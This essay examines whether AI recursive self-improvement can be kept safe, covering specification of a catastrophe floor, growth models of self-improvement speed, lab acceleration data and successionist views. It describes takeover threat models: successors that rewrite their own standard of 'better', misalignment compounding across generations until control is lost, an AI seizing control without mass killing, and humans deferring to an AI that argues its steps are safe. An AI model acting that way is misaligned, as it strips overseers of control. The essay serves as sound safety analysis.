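# Can humanity be kept above a safe floor while AI improves itself?

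## The question and its five requirements

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones. For decades it interested mainly philosophers and futurists. In 2026 two of the leading AI companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, reported early signs of it in their own laboratories and published proposals for keeping it safe. Ben Goertzel has helped to organise research on human-level AI as a field since the 2000s, according to Shapira in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. He replied to both companies in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, asking whether we can "specify, achieve, verify, maintain, and enforce a non-catastrophic state for our species" while self-improvement runs unchecked.

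### What the companies proposed

In *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark describe how the company is handing a growing share of AI development to its own model, Claude. They think a slowdown would probably be good if the world could arrange one, and they want the option of a pause, which does not currently exist. A laboratory that paused alone would mostly change which laboratory leads. Well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to check that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to decide what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Favaro and Clark compare this to arms control, but concede that arms-control regimes took decades to build and that AI does not allow that much time.

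OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the same month, starts from the same observation and proposes a programme for the United States government. OpenAI wants Congress to build a national framework from the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, would evaluate the most capable ones before release and recommend safeguards, but it could not block a release. The government would also tighten export controls to protect the American lead in computing power, and invest in AI-enabled biodefence and cybersecurity so that defensive capabilities grow faster than offensive ones.

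Goertzel summarises the two papers as "slow down" and "let us win". That is a little unfair to OpenAI, which leaves the pace of AI to democratic decision and whose position had moved by September. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for international standards on when development should slow or stop, even if that limits capabilities. Goertzel also admits he has a stake in the debate, since he is building a decentralised AI system and argues that it is the safest route. But his central complaint holds up without that argument. A pause gives somebody time to build a safe system, and a national lead influences who gets to build it, but in either case someone still has to build it and establish that it is safe.

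### From Good's machine to full RSI

The idea is much older than either company. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Those activities include designing machines, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better one. Good, a British mathematician who had worked alongside Alan Turing, expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought the first such machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. With his five verbs, Goertzel more or less tries to spell out that condition.

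Researchers would now call Good's machine artificial superintelligence (ASI), an AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI about as capable as a human across most cognitive work. To start, the loop needs only a machine that is as good at designing AI as the people who designed it. Such a machine might be poor at many other things, so it need not be AGI or ASI.

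Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky with popularising the term RSI, but still regards the concept as speculative. Yudkowsky took Good's paragraph as the starting point for *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, his study of what an AI gains by reinvesting its intelligence in improving itself. The definition has hardly changed since. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, defines RSI as an AI system designing and creating a better AI system, which designs and creates an even better one, and so on.

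Companies disagree about how much of the designing AI must do for it to count as RSI, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). Some count any case where AI contributes to improving models, while others count only AI that works towards that goal autonomously. RSI has been going on for years by the loose definition, since programmers have long used one generation of models to help write the code for the next, but it has not begun by the strict one. People who argue about whether RSI is "here" are often just using different definitions.

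In assisted research, people do the research and use AI for parts of it, such as writing code. In directed research, AI does most of the work, including running the experiments, while people choose the goals and judge the results. In full recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems decide what to try, judge the results and build the successor without any human direction.

The leading laboratories are somewhere between assisted and directed research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can take on clearly specified pieces of research, including some that would take a skilled human several days. OpenAI wants an automated researcher by March 2028, still under human supervision. Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of its model research and development, also under supervision. It describes futures in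 which progress stalls, AI does most of the work while humans direct it, or full RSI arrives, and it thinks the world is probably heading into the second, directed research. Lehane writes that fully autonomous RSI is not happening today and that OpenAI should not pursue it until the company can do so safely. OpenAI adds that it does not yet know how to get there safely.

A laboratory could slide from directed research into full RSI without anyone deciding that it should. Conitzer imagines an AI that does everything except approve its own steps. The humans who approve the steps gradually stop understanding them, but carry on because the AI argues that it is safe. He compares them to a judge who must decide on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant "high-risk", and who may never go against the label. If experienced judges defer to a simple system in a familiar setting, engineers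 will find it hard to push back against a superhuman one.

So the presence of a human signature does not settle much, and Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, offer a better test. They ask who validates each improvement. A person may review every change; or an automatic signal, such as a test suite, may do the checking while people audit the outcomes; or the system may validate its own changes with no human review, which makes the loop closed. They also ask whether the standard of "better" stays fixed. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed improve a system against a fixed outside standard. In open-ended RSI the system can rewrite the standard too. That is the dangerous case, because a series of successors could then improve steadily by their own lights while getting worse for everyone else. (The survey covers published papers, so it reveals little about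 what goes on inside the companies.)

### The safe floor

Alignment means an AI system has the goals and limits its makers intend. Lehane defines misalignment as a model pursuing an objective in ways that violate human intent or established boundaries, and notes that a model can be misaligned without being conscious or malicious.

Goertzel thinks the word "alignment" has done a lot of damage because people slide between two meanings of it. In the "warm" sense, an aligned system shares our goals and is on our side. In the "cold" sense, it may want or feel anything, in its own alien way, as long as it never does something horrible to us. He would rather call the cold sense "acatastrophe", or staying above the floor. He argues that almost every serious argument about AI catastrophe depends only on the cold sense.

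Either can occur without the other. An AI whose tastes and purposes we can't understand might leave humanity unharmed or even help it, and an AI with recognisably human values might lead us into disaster, as plenty of humans have done. Goertzel's example of confusing the two is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who puts the odds of human extinction through AI at ten to twenty percent and proposes to give superintelligent machines "maternal instincts". Hinton admits that he does not know how anyone would do this. In Goertzel's view, Hinton identifies a threat to human survival but prescribes human warmth, the most difficult kind of remedy.

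The safe floor restates the cold target as an outcome in which nothing destroys humanity, enslaves it or permanently strips it of control over its future. Goertzel's list of catastrophes includes killing off the species, enslaving it, tormenting it and ruining its members' lives. Control fits less easily with his views, since he likes to quote a late friend's advice to relax because "nothing is under control". Yet he also objects to forcing humanity into an irreversible change it did not choose. Anthropic's fear of losing control of the models is similar, so the two sides differ less on this point than their rhetoric suggests.

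The floor may not be easier to reach than warm alignment, even though it requires less. Ruling out extinction doesn't require anyone to settle what the good life is. But the floor must never be breached, which leaves much less room for error. An AI that shares our values most of the time might still be useful to work with, whereas a single breach of the floor may be final. To avoid catastrophes, an AI also has to recognise one coming, which probably takes some grasp of what people care about.

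### Five demands on one laboratory

Suppose a laboratory's model is about to design its successor. The chips are ready, the model has drafted a plan, and a rival is perhaps three months behind. What would the laboratory need before letting the model go ahead?

It would have to *specify* the floor by writing down what counts as falling below it, precisely enough to tell an acceptable successor from an unacceptable one. People who have tried this did not get far. In October 2026 Conitzer joined a working group at an event of FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, to list the conditions under which it would make sense to proceed with RSI. One member could not imagine any reasonable list and dropped out. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions as varied as fixing cyber vulnerabilities, making sure that the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes, and deeply understanding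 how to align more advanced systems with what is good for humanity. Conitzer attributes this to the members' quite different pictures of what RSI would lead to.

To *achieve* the floor, the laboratory must then produce a successor that meets the specification. It might ask its present model to do the safety research. Conitzer objects that the model that takes over alignment research is the last model humans align, so everything depends on how well they aligned it.

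*Verifying* requires evidence of the successor's safety that would convince someone who does not already trust the laboratory. Current practice falls short even for models that humans direct. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risk from automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, METR found that a survey on model use cited by Anthropic provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

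The successor will design its own successor, and the laboratory has to *maintain* the floor through every generation that follows. Anthropic fears that today's occasional misalignment could build up over generations, becoming more common and harder to understand, until humans can no longer control the models.

*Enforcing* the floor means making everyone else who could build such a system respect it, including those who would prefer not to. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever continues development while others pause could take the lead.

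A laboratory cannot make up for failing one of these requirements by doing very well at the other four. If its specification rules out mass death but omits loss of human control, the successor may pass every test and still take over, and better tests would only make the engineers more confident. If the laboratory builds a safe successor but cannot verify it, it cannot tell that successor from a dangerous one or prove to a nervous rival that it is safe. If it can verify a successor but cannot maintain safety through later ones, the assurance lasts only one generation. And a laboratory that meets all its own safety requirements still gives no protection against a careless laboratory elsewhere.

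If each requirement had a 90% chance of being met, and the five chances were independent, the chance of meeting all five would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%. This figure is rough, because the chances are surely not independent. A well-aligned model might help with verifying and maintaining, and a laboratory that fools itself about the specification will probably fool itself about the tests. Missing a requirement also doesn't guarantee disaster, since an unverified successor may happen to be harmless. But humanity would then have survived by luck, which it couldn't rely on for the next generation.

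Faster AI progress makes all five requirements harder to meet. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict many years of progress at the current rate within months, once AI agents automate AI research. A specification written for one model could be out of date before anyone has agreed on it, and engineers would have less time to correct a flawed design. Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, even with humans still in charge. More generations each year would also create more chances for something to go wrong. The effect may be worst for enforcement. A rival three months behind is practically level if a generation takes a year, but if a generation takes a week, that rival is thirteen generations behind and has a far stronger reason to cheat.

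## How fast self-improvement could run

Whether a generation takes a year or a week depends on two opposing effects. Better AI does more research, which produces better AI, so progress speeds up. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work, which slows progress. Economists had a model of effects like these long before it was needed for AI, and it is simple enough to work through by hand.

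### The growth equation

Let A stand for software capability, meaning the amount of useful AI work a laboratory can get out of a fixed stock of chips. If a better algorithm lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers of the same quality, A has doubled. Let R stand for research effort. The speed of progress is then

dA/dt = k·R^λ·A^(1−β)

Here the constant k sets the overall pace, and λ is the return to research effort. λ is 1 if doubling the effort doubles the speed of progress, and lower if the extra researchers mostly repeat each other's work. β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed team would improve the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, it would add the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total.

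While people do the research, R grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. Once AI does it, R grows in step with A, because better software means more researchers on the same chips. Putting A in place of R gives

dA/dt = k·A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, k·A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, every improvement raises the growth rate. If the two are equal, the growth rate stays constant. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls as the software gets better. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, so the growth rate rises when r is above 1. r is roughly the number of times the software doubles when total research effort doubles.

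If β = 1 and λ = 1.2, each doubling of A takes 2^(−0.2), or about 0.87, times as long as the one before. If the first takes 3 months, the second takes 2.6 and the third 2.3. The total time for any number of doublings stays below 3/(1 − 0.87), or about 23 months. Ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, would take 17 months, compared with 30 months at a constant pace. With λ = 0.8 instead, ten doublings would take five years.

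An infinite number of doublings in two years is impossible, so some limit would have to take effect first. The example's assumptions also favor rapid acceleration. A λ above 1 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the work done, which is unusual. The same r could come from λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, but the infinite series of doublings would then take almost four years, because r determines whether progress accelerates and the gap between λ and β determines how sharply.

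The assumption that the first doubling takes three months matters even more. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (an analysis based partly on a contest to train a small language model quickly) estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of about 1.6 a year, which is lower than some earlier estimates. At that rate, one doubling takes about 18 months, and the series in the example would take eleven years. Starting with a three-month doubling therefore assumes that automation has already made research about six times as fast.

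Nobody knows r precisely. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, writing for the research organisation Forethought in 2025, argued that fully automated AI research could set off a "software intelligence explosion", a burst of accelerating progress without any extra chips. They judged from past efficiency gains that r was more likely above 1 than below it. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a follow-up by Davidson and Houlden, used values from 0.4 to 3.6, centred on about 1.2. With β at 1, an r of 0.4 makes each doubling take 50% longer than the one before. If r is 3.6 and the first doubling takes three months, all later doublings would fit into the next eighteen days.

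Davidson and Houlden therefore include a ceiling on how efficient software can become. They think it about 60% likely that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about 20% likely that more than ten would. These are guesses about a process nobody has observed, but a central estimate above 1 offers little comfort to a laboratory deciding whether to start it.

### What could slow it down

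The equation's weakest assumption is probably that research effort grows as fast as the software does. Researchers need chips to run experiments, and a laboratory that doubles its AI researchers does not automatically double its chips. If effort depends equally on researchers and computing power, doubling the researchers alone raises it by 41% instead of 100%. The effective λ in the example then falls from 1.2 to 0.6, which lowers r enough that progress no longer accelerates.

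People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. This does seem to be happening. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who attributes a very large part of the recent acceleration to efficiency gains. But some ideas work only in small models, and a laboratory has to do a large training run to find out which. We can't settle the question from past data, because the numbers of researchers and chips grew together and it is hard to tell which caused the progress.

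Under Amdahl's law, from computer engineering, the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the speed of the whole. If AI does a share p of the work, s times as fast as before, the whole process runs 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. If AI does 90% of a laboratory's work fifty times as fast, the laboratory moves about 8.5 times as fast. Even infinitely fast AI would make it only ten times as fast. Anthropic ran into this limit with code review and then with ideas, because its staff now come up with far more projects and tools than the company can pursue. A laboratory can escape the limit by automating the remaining 10% as well, but then no humans remain in the process.

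Part of that last tenth is judgement about which experiments are worth running. Anthropic tested Claude on 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude was given the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session had ended, then chose between that step and the researcher's. It preferred the step from Anthropic's best model 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. But in 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' steps only about 20% of the time.

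Claude is getting good at catching researchers' mistakes, but that is still some way from replacing researchers. Anthropic responds that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, see what breaks, and fix it. If that is most of the job, an AI with mediocre research taste could still do most of it.

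Every loop also needs a way to tell an improvement from a mistake. Chen and colleagues find that self-improvement works about as well as the checks behind it, best with a formal proof checker and worst when a model assesses itself. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that 69% of 45 recent systems improve against a target that a machine can check automatically, such as a test suite or an answer key. It also counts 55 self-improvement loops across 22 domains. All but two of the loops relied on automatic tests, simulations or the reproduction of a known result, and eight of the domains had no loop.

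This limit slows safety research more than capabilities research. A computer can measure whether a training run got faster or whether a model predicts text better, which makes a good deal of AI research easy to check. Nobody has a comparable check for whether the resulting model is safe. A laboratory that automates whatever it can measure will therefore tend to speed up capabilities first.

### What Anthropic's figures show

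Anthropic reports that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code being merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. When it polled 130 research staff in March, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks this estimate is also too high, partly because METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

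Anthropic tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and Anthropic recommends using it only to compare a model with another model or a person. It does not mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast. The task also has a fixed goal and an automatic check, conditions under which one would expect AI to do best.

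The growth equation depends on how much faster the models themselves improve. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks to estimate this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that models were improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the factor were 1.3 or 3.

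Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes an estimate based on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), but only 1.4 times as fast when it included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

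A factor of two is well below four or eight, and Amdahl's law may explain why. If AI made two thirds of the work four times as fast but didn't speed up the rest, the whole would go twice as fast.

Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers. In the public version of an August report, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public statement was technically true, but most readers would have imagined a smaller number.

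The acceleration may also have a more ordinary explanation. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread running since 2024, notes that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. These models learn to work through a problem before answering, using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Nobody credited coding agents for that jump, because they were not good enough yet. Anthropic's jump in late 2025 looks much the same, so it may be the same gain arriving later.

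Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* lends this some support. It found that progress sped up on three of its four measures around the time reasoning models arrived. The exception was a coding benchmark that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions developers had not trained their models for.

METR also thinks that causes other than AI influenced the late-2025 acceleration, so both accounts may be partly right. A one-off gain leaves progress on a steeper straight line, whereas feedback with r above 1 keeps bending the line upwards, and a year of data is too little to tell the two apart.

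### The break in OpenAI's loss curve

OpenAI's data show a much sharper break. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's record of loss in pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, so a perfect predictor would score zero. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

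*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to these scores. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. One would normally expect the curve to flatten, because each further cut in loss takes disproportionately more computing power.

Seven is such a large multiple partly because the earlier line was so flat. Mowshowitz notes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while OpenAI made its gains in later stages of training. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. On this account, two years of ordinary human research and a stock of unused computing power would have taken effect all at once. OpenAI's Greg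 Brockman similarly described the model released around the break as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw doesn't insist that this is the whole story, but any claim that AI caused the break has to explain it better than this account does.

The measurements may also be unreliable. OpenAI tested its models on a small set of its own code, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o it changed how its models split text into pieces. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, but Mowshowitz doubts it.

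Even a perfect measurement of loss would miss large differences in capability. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of that difference comes from reinforcement learning, and Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not capture its effect.

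Two broad capability indexes show no break like the one in OpenAI's loss, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, METR's rough factor of two is a better guide to the current speed of progress than the factor of seven.

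### When research might run without people

Anthropic cites a simpler trend in the length of software tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a task takes a human. Claude Opus 3 could complete four-minute tasks in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete 90-minute tasks a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 could complete twelve-hour tasks a year after that. The doubling time has shortened from seven months to about four. If that pace continues, in 2027 models could complete tasks that take a person weeks.

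OpenAI's figures are consistent with this. The share of two-to-four-hour tasks that its agents finish unaided rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, according to *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), published by the Chinese outlet 虎嗅网. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

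Forecasts of full automation mostly extrapolate from trends like these. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, interprets METR's assessment to mean that full RSI could be less than a year away, several months earlier than in *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast scenario. He calls this a naive extrapolation and says bottlenecks could still appear. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027, and OpenAI's target for a supervised automated researcher is March 2028. These similar dates are not independent, since everyone is looking at much the same curves. They also depend on AI's judgement improving along with its other abilities, and there is much less evidence for that than for improvement in coding.

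Anthropic's three possible futures match the possible outcomes of the growth equation fairly well. In one of them, the stall, growth in AI capabilities slows. Good judgement might not come from more data and computing power, so that progress has to wait for a new idea, or the world might run short of chips or electricity. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because no capability it can measure has levelled off so far. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a curve that will flatten later can look exponential until it does. Even if progress stalled, society would still have a lot to adapt to. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to find software flaws, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious ones, faster than people could fix them.

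Anthropic considers directed research the most likely future. A company of 100 people might then do the work of 10,000 or more, but the steps that still depend on humans would limit the pace, as Amdahl's law describes. The equation applies without a human term only under full recursive self-improvement (RSI), where computing power and the discovery of further efficiencies would set the pace.

### Less time for each generation

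The faster a laboratory develops new models, the less time there is to test each one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from these models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automated research. It published the review on November 5, sixteen weeks later. A warning after that delay is still useful if each generation of models takes a year, but less useful if generations come faster.

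In the worked example, if METR began another eleven-week assessment just after the tenth doubling, the software's capability would have doubled about four more times by the time it finished. METR would be reporting on a system one-sixteenth as capable as the one then running. Understanding why a model behaves as it does usually takes longer than testing whether it misbehaves, and governments take longer still to decide how to respond. AI could speed up some of the safety work too, but mostly the parts whose results are easy to check.

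In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), worries that AI progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He believes that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is helping to build AI. He thinks that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if laboratories spent it on alignment. In the worked example, the whole run of doublings takes less than two years.

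## Specifying it: what counts as a non-catastrophic state

An extra year or two of alignment work would help only if laboratories knew what they were aiming for. If a laboratory's policy were simply that no successor may cause a catastrophe, its engineers could not use it to accept or reject a design. They would need to know whether a disease that kills a million people counts as a catastrophe, and whether a comfortable world in which AI makes all the decisions does. They would also need to know whether a one-in-a-thousand chance is acceptable, and if so, whether that is per year or per century.

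A usable specification needs four parts: the outcomes it excludes, the people it protects, the period it covers and the probability of failure it allows. For example, a laboratory might require that the chance of AI killing a tenth of the world's population, or permanently taking control away from humanity, stay below 1% over the next fifty years. People could dispute every part of this requirement, but they could also use it to assess a proposed successor AI.

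Most arguments about the word "catastrophe" concern only the first part, but the other three can matter just as much. For example, a 1% limit is strict if it covers a whole century and very loose if it applies separately to every new model.

### Candidate floors

The narrowest floor excludes only extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define extinction literally, as no living member of *Homo sapiens* remaining. A disaster that killed billions would not count if anyone survived. They point out that this definition makes extinction hard to bring about, because people live all over the world and some depend very little on modern infrastructure. It also makes "no extinction" a poor standard for a laboratory, since hardly anyone would call the deaths of seven billion people acceptable.

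Yudkowsky deliberately set a bar nearly as low, to show that he was not asking for perfection. In *AGI Ruin*, which he wrote in 2022 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he says he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people if it performed one enormous task, such as preventing anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world. He counts alignment as solved if anyone at all survives. He thinks practically all of the difficulty is in getting the risk that everyone dies below near-certainty, and that getting it under 5% would then take only slightly more effort.

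Yudkowsky's bar reflects how hard he thinks the problem is, so someone who disagrees about the difficulty has no reason to adopt it as a standard.

Goertzel defines catastrophe more broadly. Besides killing, enslavement and torment, he counts anything that does major harm to humans over the near to medium term, even if it produces a magnificent successor. He calls this a very low bar, but his wording makes it higher than that, because "ruining" people's lives could cover mass unemployment. He does worry that poor countries will suffer badly between the first human-level AGI and a mature superintelligence. Rich countries might pay their citizens a basic income once machines do the work, he writes, but he asks who would pay it in the Central African Republic.

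Philosophers who study these risks usually use a different concept, existential catastrophe. Nick Bostrom's 2002 definition, as Sienicki and Sienicki summarise it, covers both the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth and a future in which it survives but permanently loses most of what it could have achieved. In *The Precipice*, which Slate Star Codex reviewed, Toby Ord similarly calls a disaster existential if it destroys humanity or permanently ruins its potential. Survivors who could never rebuild a civilisation would have suffered an existential catastrophe, as would a large, prosperous population that had permanently lost all influence over its future.

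These floors disagree about quite ordinary examples:

| Outcome | Extinction only | Major harm to humans | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI-designed disease kills two billion people, and the survivors rebuild | Acceptable | Excluded | Acceptable |
| People live comfortably but have permanently lost any say in the future | Acceptable | Unclear | Excluded |
| Over several generations, people freely turn themselves into digital minds until no biological humans remain | Excluded | Acceptable | Depends on whether digital minds carry on humanity's future |

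"Acceptable" here means only that the floor does not rule the outcome out. If the safe floor excludes only destruction, enslavement and permanent loss of control, then humanity would remain above it even after the disease in the first row killed two billion people. No government would accept that reading, so a practical specification needs a separate limit on mass death, whether or not humanity recovers.

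Another reason to list death and loss of control separately is that an AI might take over without killing most people. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* treats the number of deaths as a further question once an AI has taken over. An AI might kill people to make its takeover more likely to succeed or to keep power afterwards. If it didn't need to kill for either purpose, most people might survive. A laboratory that tested only for willingness to kill could miss a system that was willing to take control.

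Permanent loss of control is hard to specify because nobody can observe permanence. Sienicki and Sienicki note that a society's failure to recover by some date does not prove that it never will. A laboratory deciding whether its successor is acceptable therefore has to specify something it can check now. One candidate is their account of meaningful human agency, in which people can in practice shape the objectives that matter, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. Losing those abilities would be a good reason to stop, even though it would not prove that the loss was permanent.

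All of these definitions refer to "humanity" or "humans" in general, which leaves open whom the floor protects. A species can survive while a whole country starves. Sienicki and Sienicki's measure of agency likewise does not settle how influence is spread among people. If a hundred people used an obedient AI to rule everyone else forever, humans would in a sense still be in control, even though most people would have no control. A specification meant to exclude this outcome has to do so explicitly.

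### Replacement by a worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, rejects the assumption behind all of these floors, that the future should continue to belong to humans. He thinks the moral aim of AGI should be a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life in their place. He told WIRED, in an article reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, that his events are about a posthuman transition, not about AGI that remains a tool forever. If he is right, humanity's disappearance need not be a catastrophe.

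Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports the argument Faggella made at a symposium in New York. He argues that consciousness makes experience and moral value possible, and that there may be nothing rarer or more precious. He compares it to a flame and humanity to the torch that currently carries it. If AI could spread the flame much further, and have experiences better than any we can imagine, he sees no good reason to insist that humanity keep carrying it.

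The audience included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape American AI policy. A researcher at one of the major AI companies told Vox's reporter that he would not mind if humans died out, because AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in it. According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier thinks few people hold such beliefs, but that those who do are in positions of great influence. So a laboratory can't assume that everyone working on its next AI system wants humanity to survive.

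The argument for passing the torch to AI works only if the successor is conscious, however clever it is. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* lists what would make its author more willing to accept AI successors, including consciousness, clearly distinct individuals, and art, science and curiosity. It also expresses doubt that minds built by deep learning need to be conscious. A laboratory that wanted to build a worthy successor would therefore need a longer specification than one that wanted only to keep humans alive, and the specification would have to include consciousness, which nobody knows how to test for.

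Vox replies to Faggella that value is always value to someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves. This doesn't quite answer him, because a conscious successor would also be valuable to itself. *Why I am not a successionist* makes a better objection by distinguishing evolving into something new, as our ancestors did, from being displaced. Suppose chimpanzees had raised llamas for meat, and the llamas had become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilised the chimpanzees and taken over the planet. The llamas' virtue would not make them the chimpanzees' descendants. The author would still want a worthy AI successor if human extinction were nearly inevitable, but would not choose one over a human future.

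Goertzel has some sympathy with Faggella. He has written that it is all right for species and civilisations to rise and fall, but he is also a grandfather who would very much like the human species to continue. His test is whether humans consent. He would not call it a catastrophe if they chose over generations to upload themselves and become something else, but he would if somebody forced an irreversible change on them too quickly for them to have a say.

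Consent is a good criterion for the specification because it lets a laboratory exclude forced replacement without first deciding whether machines would be worthier than people. It also keeps the choice open, since humanity can still hand over to a successor later if it stays in control, but can't reverse its own extinction. If Faggella is right about how good a machine's experiences could be, waiting would mean forgoing some of that good, but a few centuries are short compared with the future he has in mind.

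Some people try to avoid the choice altogether, with proposals that don't require anyone to breach the floor. Forethought considers a deal in which present values govern the region of space around us while AI devotes distant regions to whatever is objectively best. In Faggella's *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*, an interview with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, the successor is a wiser civilisation that uses AI tools to help people think more clearly.

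But consent is hard to define, starting with whether everyone must agree or only a majority. One biologist at the New York symposium expected that only a select group would make it through a merger with AI. Future generations can't vote, and if an AI were far more persuasive than any human, it could probably get people to consent to almost anything. At a minimum, people who refused would need a real option to stay as they are, and the decision would have to be slow enough for others to learn from those who went first.

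### The risk budget

No laboratory can promise that a catastrophe is impossible, so each needs a risk budget, which is the total probability of catastrophe that the laboratory or its regulator will tolerate over a stated period or number of AI generations. This total is easy to underestimate, because a risk that looks small for one generation can become very large over many.

Let h₁ be the chance that the first generation causes a catastrophe, h₂ the chance that the second does if the first did not, and so on. The chance of getting through n generations is

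S(n) = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ)

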